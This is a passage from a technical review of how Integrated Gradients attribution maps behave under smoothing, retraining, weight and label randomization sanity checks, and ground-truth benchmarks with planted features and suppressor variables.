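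IG can be discontinuous for ReLU networks, as the earlier example of |x₁ − x₂| shows, although Fokkema and colleagues write that it is always continuous. The credits for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) also jump, from 1 and 0 at (1, 0.99) to 0 and 1.01 at (1, 1.01). *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used the same function to show that explanations based on the plain gradient jump where x₁ = x₂.

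Lundstrom and colleagues also calculate how fast IG's credits can change when the network's gradient changes only gradually. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. IG fails this condition wherever its credits jump. But suppose the network's gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, the slope for pixel i is at most M in size, and the pixel's values span a range r. Pixel i's credit is then Lipschitz continuous with constant at most

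M + rL/2

To see why, compare IG at two images x and y. The difference in pixel i's credit has two parts. The first is the change in the input multiplier, which is at most the distance between the images, times an average slope of at most M. The second is the change in the average slope, times a multiplier of at most r. At position α, the lines from the baseline to x and y are α times as far apart as the images, so the average slope changes by at most L/2 times the distance between the images.

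Smoothing the maximum with a softplus of β = 100 changes its output by at most 0.007. The constant is then about 19, so changing one pixel by 0.02 can move a credit by at most 0.38. Between (1, 0.99) and (1, 1.01), the credit for x₁ falls from 0.62 to 0.38, whereas without smoothing it falls from 1 to 0. Less smoothing gives a weaker guarantee. Myana and colleagues, who smooth ReLU networks by averaging over nearby inputs, find that the limit on how fast the gradient changes is inversely proportional to the width of the smoothing. Many vision transformers already use smooth activations, so smoothing them is unnecessary, but computing the exact constants for a deep network is intractable.

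*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead adds random noise to the input and guarantees that no image change below a certain size can alter the certified map. Like the stable maps of Myana and colleagues, a certified map can be robust without being accurate.

### When retraining changes the map

Retraining a network can also change its attribution map for the same image. *Signal or noise?* compares maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds were all accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Implementation invariance applies only to networks that compute the same function, and equally accurate networks generally don't. The low correlation therefore doesn't show a conflict with the axiom, although the paper presents it as one.

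Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related theorem about ranking features by their overall importance in a model. When features are strongly correlated, a model can often use one in place of another, and the random seed may determine which it uses. The theorem assumes that feature j is more important than feature k in some retrained models and less important in others. No ranking can then be faithful to every model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers every pair of features, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

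The proof follows from the definitions: a stable ranking is the same for all the models, and a complete ranking must put either j or k first. Either choice contradicts the models that have the opposite order.

The theorem is correct, and a computer has checked its proof, but it adds little to its assumption. If models disagree, a single ranking obviously can't agree with all of them. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often retrained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since IG has both.

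The theorem is a reason not to treat an attribution map as a fact about the data, though it doesn't limit what the map can reveal about one fixed network. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly identical. If pixels x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the functions f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ make the same predictions, but IG gives all the credit to the first pixel for f and to the second for g. The total for the two pixels is the same in both cases, so adding up credits over a region can remove some of the instability.

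Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. IG satisfies linearity, so the average of the IG maps for 25 networks is exactly the map for a combined network that averages their scores. The averaged map therefore explains the combined network's predictions, but it may not match the map of any single network.

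## Whether the maps change when the model's weights are randomized

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when we erase that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomization tests based on this idea. IG's results were mixed, although some later authors write that it failed. On maps of absolute values, the photograph stayed visible after the researchers replaced many weights with random numbers, but the signed credits soon had nothing in common with the original ones.

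### The two tests

The model parameter randomization test compares a trained network's map with the map from a copy that has random weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in three ways: all at once, one layer at a time with the others left as trained, and cumulatively from the output layer to the input, which they call cascading randomization. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

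The data randomization test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 8. Large networks can memorize such labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps for test images with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

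For photographs, they used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They used only these smaller networks for the label test.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels by credit in each map and correlates the two rankings, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One uses the signed credits and the other uses their absolute values, which treat +0.3 and −0.3 as equal. For photographs, the paper adds two more measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches by their mean, their contrast and how they vary together. The other measure is the correlation between histograms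 of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a map.

### What the tests found

The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map by weighting the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps barely changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. They also applied it to a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, and the trained network's map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

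Adebayo and colleagues found that IG's maps looked similar after randomization even though the ranking of their credits changed, and they did not say whether IG passed or failed. In IG's map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, they could still make out the bird after randomizing several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation of absolute values, the SSIM and the HOG correlation reflected this similarity. But the rank correlation of signed credits dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. On this measure, IG's curve coincided with that of the plain gradient, which passed the test.

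The label test gave a similar result. The signs of IG's credits changed, but the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging the maps by eye could mistake one from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

Later summaries often mention only the visual result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, write that IG "fails sanity checks when applied to images". The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) is more careful, reporting that only two methods fully passed and that for some others a metric detected the change although the maps looked very similar.

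### Why the axioms allow similar maps

A method can satisfy every axiom and still produce maps that look the same for a trained network and one with random weights. Suppose an image has four pixels, the baseline is black, and both networks are linear.

| Brightness | Trained weight | Credit in trained network | Random weight | Credit in random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
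| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two maps are almost identical in absolute value, even though the trained network's largest weights are on the two darkest pixels. Both maps are correct, because in a linear network each IG credit equals the effect of removing that pixel, and removing a bright pixel has a large effect in both networks.

The axioms constrain how a method divides credit for each function separately. Implementation invariance requires networks that compute the same function to get the same credits, but no axiom requires the credits to change when the function does. The input multiplier, here the pixel's brightness, is the same for the trained and randomized networks, so their maps share an overall pattern.

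Completeness does require the total credit to change when the output changes. In the example, the credits sum to 2.1 for the trained network and 0.2 for the random one. Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to lie between −1 and 1, which hides the total, as they acknowledge.

The dummy axiom can require part of a map to stay the same when the weights are randomized. For example, if a classifier crops away some pixels, they get zero credit whatever the weights are, because they can't affect its output.

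Adebayo and colleagues identified the role of the multiplier themselves. They point out that for a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise, while the IG map is a noisy version of the image. Their formula for this case contains a stray factor of 1/2, which would violate completeness. They also multiplied an image by random numbers in place of gradients and found that the image dominated the result, especially when the image was mostly black.

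The architecture also helps edges stand out in the maps, even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds into nine ReLUs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights linking it to the active ones. In an evenly coloured area, the nine are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. With a black baseline and no constant terms, the same ReLUs are active along the whole line from baseline to image, so IG is exactly this gradient multiplied by the pixel's brightness.

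### How shared zeros inflate the rank correlation

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of IG, wrote *A Note About* in response to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which compared only absolute values. They point out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and that IG with a black baseline gives these pixels zero credit for every network. In a ranking by absolute value, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, which the rank correlation counts as agreement.

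Suppose the absolute credits are (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3) for one network and (0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 1) for another. The three zeros share the average of ranks 1 to 3, so the ranks are (2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6) and (2, 2, 2, 6, 5, 4). The products of the two maps' deviations from the average rank of 3.5 sum to 11.5, and each map's squared deviations sum to 15.5, so the rank correlation is 11.5/15.5 ≈ 0.74. Without the zeros it would be −1, because the other three credits are in reverse order.

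For a large image, we can calculate the effect in general. If a fraction z of the pixels have zero credit in both maps and the other credits are unrelated, the rank correlation is

3z / (1 + z + z²)

| Pixels with zero credit in both maps | Correlation if the other credits are unrelated | Correlation if the other credits are in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | 0.48 | −0.03 |
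| 50% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On an image that is 80% black, this measure cannot fall below about 0.97, whatever the two networks compute. A value close to 1 on MNIST is therefore no evidence that IG is insensitive to the weights.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits, using only the pixels that are not black. The correlation of absolute values fell sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, but levelled off at about 0.4. They attribute the remaining correlation to the input multiplier. When the weights are random, the gradients are effectively random numbers, and IG multiplies them by the pixels' brightness. Two maps made this way, sharing only the image, had an average correlation of 0.424. The map from the randomized network was therefore about as similar to the original as we would expect if no learned information remained.

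A short calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the random gradients follow a normal distribution. The logarithm of a credit's size is then the logarithm of the brightness plus the logarithm of the gradient's size. The brightness term has variance 1 and is the same in both maps. The gradient term has variance π²/8, or about 1.23, and is independent between the maps. The correlation between the logarithms of the credit sizes in the two maps is therefore 1/(1 + 1.23) ≈ 0.45.

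For signed credits, the correlation dropped to zero even when Sundararajan and Taly included the black pixels. If a random network gives about as many negative credits as positive ones, the black pixels' zero credits are in the middle of its ranking, where they add nothing to the correlation.

They also recommend showing positive and negative credits in separate colour channels. As they randomized the network, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative in these maps. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. They accept that researchers still need to study how people read these differences.

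Their experiments cover only IG on MNIST. Photographs usually have far fewer pixels that exactly equal the baseline, so shared zeros explain less of the result for Inception v3. But the SSIM has a similar weakness. If two patches both have a mean near zero, their SSIM is approximately

(2c + C) / (v₁ + v₂ + C)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two patches, c is their covariance, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For values between −1 and 1, C is usually 0.0036. When we scale a map by its largest credit, most of the other credits can become tiny. If two unrelated patches each have a standard deviation of 0.01, their SSIM is 0.0036/0.0038, or 0.95. Large areas with little credit can therefore make two unrelated maps seem similar.

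Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing IG maps of 50 photographs to random noise, which gave an average SSIM of only 0.0002. This comparison could not reveal the problem because the noise had a high variance everywhere, unlike a real IG map. A better control would multiply the noise by the photograph, as Sundararajan and Taly did for the digits.

### IG without the input multiplier

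To test the role of the multiplier, Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied cascading randomization to an Inception network and computed both ordinary IG and the average gradient without the multiplier. From the third step onwards, the average-gradient maps looked random, while the IG maps still showed the image. The SSIM with the original map was almost half as high without the multiplier. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as they randomized the last layer.

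When the MNIST labels were shuffled, the average-gradient maps kept almost no trace of the digit, while the IG maps still showed it. The experiments used few images (ten for the averaged scores on Inception), but the results are consistent with the explanation that most of the visible similarity comes from the multiplier.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect the same of GradientSHAP, which is closely related to EG, because it also contains the multiplier. For a linear model with random weights, the EG map is noise multiplied by the difference between the picture and the average baseline. Shared zeros are less of a problem on digits, because a black pixel can get credit whenever some baselines have ink there.

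Without the multiplier, the method loses completeness and affine scale invariance. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at the maps with and without it, which shows how much of the pattern comes from the image.

Their results for text were different. They used BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they added up the signed credits over each list to get one score per word. The median similarity between the scores before and after randomization was near zero, with or without the multiplier. They explain that the multiplier varies little in this setting and that its effects probably cancel in the sum. Whether IG's picture persists after randomization therefore depends on the kind of input and on how people display the credits.

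### How much of a network survives randomization

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that an accurate map should not change completely in a cascading test. Randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the top layers do. The dummy axiom then requires zero credit for that pixel before and after the randomization.

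Binder and colleagues randomized the weights above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of IG. Evenly coloured areas, such as the surface of a lake, received little credit both before and after the randomization.

Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. They approximate the output as A(x) + B(x), where only A depends on the randomized weights. A method that satisfies linearity, such as IG, adds the maps for A and B, so randomization changes only A's part of the total. If a pixel gets 0.3 from B and 0.1 from A, and randomization changes the credit from A to −0.05, the total falls only from 0.4 to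 0.25. A map that changed completely would misrepresent the network, because part of the network's computation is unchanged.

They also prove that large activations tend to stay influential. Suppose the activations in one group are at least K times as large as those in another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations make a positive contribution to a unit, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most

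1/2 − arctan(K)/π

For K = 10, the bound is 3%. With 100 small activations for every large one, it is 25%, so the effect is weaker when large activations are rare. In the first layer, the activations are the pixel values, so under the same assumptions, bright areas tend to dominate even when every weight is random.

### Why noise passes

SSIM also gives a low score to a method that returns random numbers. If two unrelated noise patches each have a variance of 0.1, their covariance is about 0 and their SSIM is 0.0036/0.2036, or 0.02. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose patches have zero or positive covariance, those with zero covariance get the lowest expected SSIM. In this test a low score counts as good, so an uninformative map gets one of the best results.

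This matters for real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason the plain gradient passed. The same doubt applies to the evidence for IG, since a signed correlation of zero may mean that the signs depend on what the network learned or that many of them are noise.

Comparing maps from two networks trained on the same data could separate these explanations. For the electrocardiogram classifiers discussed in the previous section, the average correlation between such maps was 0.52. If signed IG maps from two trained photograph classifiers had a similar correlation, while maps from a trained and a random network had a correlation of zero, the signs would have to reflect something the networks learned.

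Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with a test of removal effects. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 regions given the most credit with blurred copies and measured how far the score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than IG and the plain gradient, even though guided backpropagation does poorly under randomization. The two tests therefore measure different things. Guided backpropagation's good result on the removal test doesn't show that it explains a particular network, because edges matter to most image classifiers, and a method that mainly finds edges could do well without depending much on the weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether the weights have any effect on a map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

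One of the two repairs proposed in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) averages each map over several noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, includes this variant. Averaging makes it harder for a method to pass just because its maps are noisy, but it doesn't remove the input multiplier, so IG maps can still resemble each other because they share the same image.

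The other repair randomizes the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, rather than how similar it stays. A map is more complex when the credit is spread less predictably over the pixels. A method that returns random numbers no longer does well, because its maps are equally complex before and after. Neither does an edge detector, because its map stays the same. But a method that always concentrated the trained network's credit on the wrong pixels could still pass.

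### When both networks should highlight the same pixels

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that the result of the test also depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else for a network to respond to. An accurate map for a trained network therefore highlights the digit, and an accurate map for a random network may do the same. In that case, similar maps are not evidence against the method.

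The same applies to the label test. A network that memorizes random labels for digits still has to tell the images apart, which it can do only by their ink. Its map should therefore somewhat resemble the map of a network trained on the correct labels, at least if we ignore the signs of the attributions.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should rely on different pixels. In one, they erased the bottom half of a digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to detect whether it was missing. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. They also put two small photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label.

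On all these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation differed clearly between the trained and the random network. When the image contained several objects, the trained network's maps highlighted the relevant one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original failure may be an artefact of the tasks, and that a corrected test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Yona and Greenfeld judged example images by eye, and their evidence does not overturn the original result for ordinary photographs. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* shows that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input, which explains why its maps can change little when the weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld did not test IG. Their criticism of the digit tasks applies to IG too, but IG might not pass the randomization test on their new tasks.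 Its multiplier is just as large on the irrelevant object as on the relevant one, so the result would depend on how small the trained network's gradients are on the irrelevant object.

### Results for IG in 2026

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) randomized all the weights of a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The test used 28 images, four from each of seven medical datasets. Lower values in the first three columns mean the map changed more. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and higher when the map changed more.

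| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| The network's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
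| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

Angelakis concludes that IG is the most sensitive to the weights on all four measures, but the results support this only for cosine similarity and divergence. On rank correlation and overlap, IG maps changed less than those of every other method except attention rollout, which traces a transformer's attention through its layers. Unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top patches by chance, but the IG maps shared 22.5%. They therefore kept some trace of the original maps, and the multiplier is a likely reason.

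The cosine of 0.628 isn't evidence that the maps are similar. They contain no negative values, so even unrelated maps have a positive cosine. For example, the absolute values of two independent lists of normally distributed numbers have a cosine of about 2/π, or 0.64. Whether a method's maps appear to change can therefore depend on the measure. The maps from RISE, which masks random parts of the image, appear unchanged when compared by cosine (0.999) but unrelated when compared by overlap (0.096).

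*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a larger test on 565 ImageNet photographs with two completely randomized networks. On ResNet-50, IG and LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, kept the most rank structure. Two versions of LRP were close behind, with similarities of 0.254 and 0.250. On VGG-16, a version of LRP kept the most, with a similarity of 0.341, so IG scored below that. IG maps of photographs therefore keep a modest similarity after complete randomization, far below the values near 1 that shared zeros produce on digits.

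In the best-controlled recent test, *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) randomized all the weights of a weather model with five different seeds. They compared the trained model's IG map with the random models' maps, and the random models' maps with each other to show how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone. In a forecast for Hurricane Laura, the trained model's map was always less similar to the random models' maps than those were to each other. The results for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors agreed with this.

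Lucatelli and colleagues note that IG did poorly on randomization tests in earlier studies, but they find that it does fairly well in theirs. They used ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation because most credits in their maps are close to zero, the same problem Sundararajan and Taly found with digits. The spatial pattern of the credits had almost no correlation with the input. This may not carry over to photographs, because a forecast for one place depends mainly on nearby conditions, whereas an object can fill a whole picture.

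*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies the weight-randomization test to IG and GradientSHAP on ResNet-50 and adds a check that shuffles the pixels of the image. A map can pass this added check without depending on the network, as an edge detector's output would. Shuffling the pixels shuffles IG's input multiplier, so an IG map would change even if all the gradients were the same constant.

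### What passing and failing show

Sarpong and Commey describe both tests as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method's output an explanation. To see why they aren't sufficient, suppose a method seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and displays the resulting numbers as a map. It passes both tests, because changing any weight or retraining on shuffled labels produces an entirely different map, but its maps don't show which pixels matter.

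Whether a correct method must pass the tests depends on what we compare. The credits in the four-pixel example are exactly right for both networks, yet a map of their absolute values would fail. The requirement is more reasonable for signed, unscaled credits, and completeness guarantees part of it, because the total of the credits has to change with the output. Guided backpropagation isn't complete, so it has no such guarantee. But the impossibility theorem shows that different functions can have identical IG credits, so even an unchanged signed map for one image would not prove that the method ignores the weights.

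A failure is more informative when it persists across many images and the network's outputs have clearly changed. Whatever the cause of such a failure, the displayed map can't help with debugging, because someone who can't tell a trained network's map from a random network's can't use it to find out what the network learned.

Neither test measures whether the credited pixels have function dependence, a local effect, a removal effect or label information. Passing them therefore doesn't support the claim that important pixels receive credit and unimportant ones do not. To test that claim, we need data in which we know which pixels are important.

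The most useful way to apply the test to a particular saliency map is to compute a second map from a randomly initialized copy of the same network and show both with their signs. In the chest X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues studied, a left-right marker is typically a bright letter on a dark background. This makes its input multiplier large, so the marker could stand out on a map of absolute values even if the network had random weights. Their experiment of swapping markers between X-rays doesn't have this problem, because they measured the change in the trained network's output directly.

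## Tests on data where the pixels that matter are known

Nobody knows which pixels a network relies on in an ordinary photograph. Dembinsky and colleagues note in their review that ground truth for an explanation requires knowing the model's internal reasoning. Some researchers therefore plant a feature in the pictures and check that the network relies on it. Others generate pictures in which only certain pixels carry label information. These two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same attribution map, because an accurate network may need pixels that carry no label information and ignore some that do.

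### Pasting objects into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-outs of objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked which part of the image each one used. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes greyed out, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%.

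In another experiment, every network classified scenes, but the number of scene classes that contained a dog varied. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, it identified the class, and removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in every scene, it didn't help identify the class, and removing it lowered that accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's credit for the dog closely followed this difference in importance, while IG's credit changed much less.

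Yang and Kim also used optimisation to find patches that looked like a dog but left the network's scores almost unchanged. In over 80% of the pictures, IG and most other methods gave the patched region much more credit than the same region without the patch, which Yang and Kim count as a false positive. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did better.

However, the benchmark keeps only the positive credits. If a network computes x₁ − x₂ and the patch brightens both pixels from 0 to 1, IG's credits are +1 and −1, as in the earlier example, and both are correct. The benchmark drops the −1 and records a credit of 1 for a patch with no overall effect. Optimising for a large change that doesn't affect the output tends to produce patches like this one, whose effects cancel. The result therefore doesn't show that IG's credits are wrong, but someone looking at such a map would wrongly conclude that the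 dog mattered.

### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

A feature can predict the label without the network using it. In one earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background was enough to identify the animal, and the dataset's creators expected correct attribution maps to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on this dataset was accurate when shown either the background alone or the animal alone.

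To rule this out, they took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered every picture in the positive class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the outer part. The birds no longer predict the label, so a network that is accurate on new pictures must detect the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, almost all the credit should go to the region where the alteration can occur. This region includes every possible position of the watermark, because a network can also use the watermark's absence.

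Zhou and colleagues tested EG, but not IG. They call it SHAP and use the whole test set as baselines. EG did best of the five methods, with 69% of the absolute credit in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A pixel inside the region therefore got roughly 3.3 times as much credit as a pixel outside it.

The other 31% isn't necessarily false credit. Suppose the 20,000 pixels in the region get +0.00005 each, and the 30,000 pixels outside it get +0.000015 or −0.000015 in equal numbers. The region then has the entire signed total of 1, but only 69% of the absolute credit. The tiny credits outside the region could be correct, since a network can respond slightly to the rest of the picture and still be accurate. They could also be sampling noise from EG's random draws.

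In principle, EG can credit the absence of a watermark as well as its presence. Suppose a network's output equals one pixel, which is 1 with the watermark and 0 without it, and half the baselines have the watermark. EG gives the pixel +0.5 when the watermark is present and −0.5 when it is absent, whereas IG with a zero baseline gives 1 and 0. But in the experiments, the maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the networks detect the watermark and default to the negative class without it.

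For watermarks, EG's share of credit in the region rose as the network became more accurate during training, and it was higher for larger lettering. The other alterations showed no such consistent trend. This inconsistency is a practical weakness, because people most need maps for artefacts they can't easily see. The watermarks consisted of white letters followed by black digits, and IG with a black baseline would give the digits no credit.

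Before using a method to explain a real network, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights it. For chest X-rays, the known feature could be a marker in the corner.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and three co-authors proposed another test, remove-and-retrain, in 2019. The tester removes the pixels with the most credit from each picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures how far the accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the network had never seen altered pictures.

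But Yang and Kim point out that the maps explain the original network, not the new one. Zhou and colleagues describe how this can make a correct map fail the test. Suppose two pixels always equal the label, and the original network uses only the first. IG correctly gives that pixel all the credit. When it is removed, a new network can use the second pixel and be just as accurate, so the test suggests that the first pixel didn't matter. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly identical, so this problem is probably common.

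The holes can also reveal the label. If a map highlights exactly the pixels of a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures how much label information is left in the altered pictures, rather than which pixels the original network used.

### Pixels that help without predicting the label

Suppose the label is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The first feature, x₁, is the label plus random noise with mean zero, and the second, x₂, is the same noise alone. Here x₂ is a suppressor because it is independent of the label, but the best model still uses it to recover the label exactly, as x₁ − x₂.

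If the label is 1 and the noise is 0.5, the input is (1.5, 0.5). The gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere, so IG with a zero baseline gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output, 1. The suppressor's credit is a third the size of x₁'s, even though the suppressor has no information about the label. EG gives the same credits if the baselines represent the training data, because both features average zero.

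This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the function x₁ − x₂ depends on x₂ at every input. The credit also matches the effect of removing x₂, since setting it to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a more general case. The noises in x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio 1 to −c × s₁/s₂. IG's credit for the suppressor, x₂, is its weight times (x₂ − x′₂), so it is non-zero whenever the noises are correlated and x₂ differs from its baseline, x′₂. The paper's formula for IG has squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear function, but the conclusion that suppressors get credit is correct.

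In one of their settings, c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5. The weights are then 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in absolute value than that of the feature that predicts the label. Adding the suppressor to x₁ raises the classifier's accuracy from about 87% to 97%. With a zero baseline, IG gives the suppressor about a third of the total absolute attribution, averaged over the data.

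Wilming and colleagues also identify methods that give the suppressor exactly zero. One uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. The best classifier subtracts just enough of x₂ to remove the noise that x₂ can predict, so its output is uncorrelated with x₂. Such methods use statistics of the training data, whereas IG uses only the network, the image and the baseline. Tests that remove features and measure the loss of accuracy can't reveal this kind of credit, because removing the suppressor also lowers accuracy.

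It is unclear how much suppressors affect maps of real photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods assigned importance to them in simulated data, but it also says that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to images and nonlinear networks. Its 64 by 64 pixel pictures contain Tetris pieces shaped like a T or an L on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a picture has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, and the network must identify which. In a harder task, the pieces vary in position and rotation. By the paper's standard, a perfect map gives credit only to pixels where the pieces are. In tasks with fixed positions, it may also credit pixels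 where a piece could have been.

They tested 16 methods, including IG with a zero baseline, on up to three types of network per task. They could not name a best method because the scores varied so much between tasks and networks, and they report IG's scores only as box plots, without printed values. Scores were usually lower on smooth backgrounds, where neighbouring pixels are alike, than on backgrounds of independent noise. When the pieces moved and rotated on smooth backgrounds, an edge filter that doesn't use the network beat nearly every method. The experiments included GradientSHAP, but with the same zero baseline as IG, so the results provide little evidence about EG with training images as baselines.

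Smooth backgrounds create suppressors. A pixel just outside the T has almost the same background value as a pixel inside it, so a network can subtract one from the other to isolate the T, just as x₁ − x₂ isolates the label. The accuracy figures suggest that the networks did this. In the simplest task, a linear classifier was right 89.7% of the time with independent noise, where the piece made up 3% of the mixture, and 100% of the time with smooth backgrounds, where the piece made up only 2%. Some of the credit outside the pieces therefore probably went to pixels that the network did use, so the lower scores don't show that IG got worse.

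### What a map should show

Clark, Wilming and Haufe consider it undesirable to credit a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that such credit defeats the purposes people want explanations for. A developer who sees credit on a marker can't tell whether the network uses it as a shortcut or merely corrects for it. Someone who wants to change a real-world outcome may act on a suppressor, which doesn't affect that outcome.

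Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the opposite view, that an explanation should show what the model uses. They consider the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on data where the two features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. One version of the Shapley value handles unknown features by averaging over examples that share the known ones. At (1, 1), it gives x₂ a credit of 1/4, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Another version fills in unknown features from their overall distribution, and it gives x₂ zero. They argue for the second version because the algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world, and changing x₂ never changes that output.

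IG and EG both agree with the second version. The table compares x₂ in this example with the suppressor, using a zero baseline.

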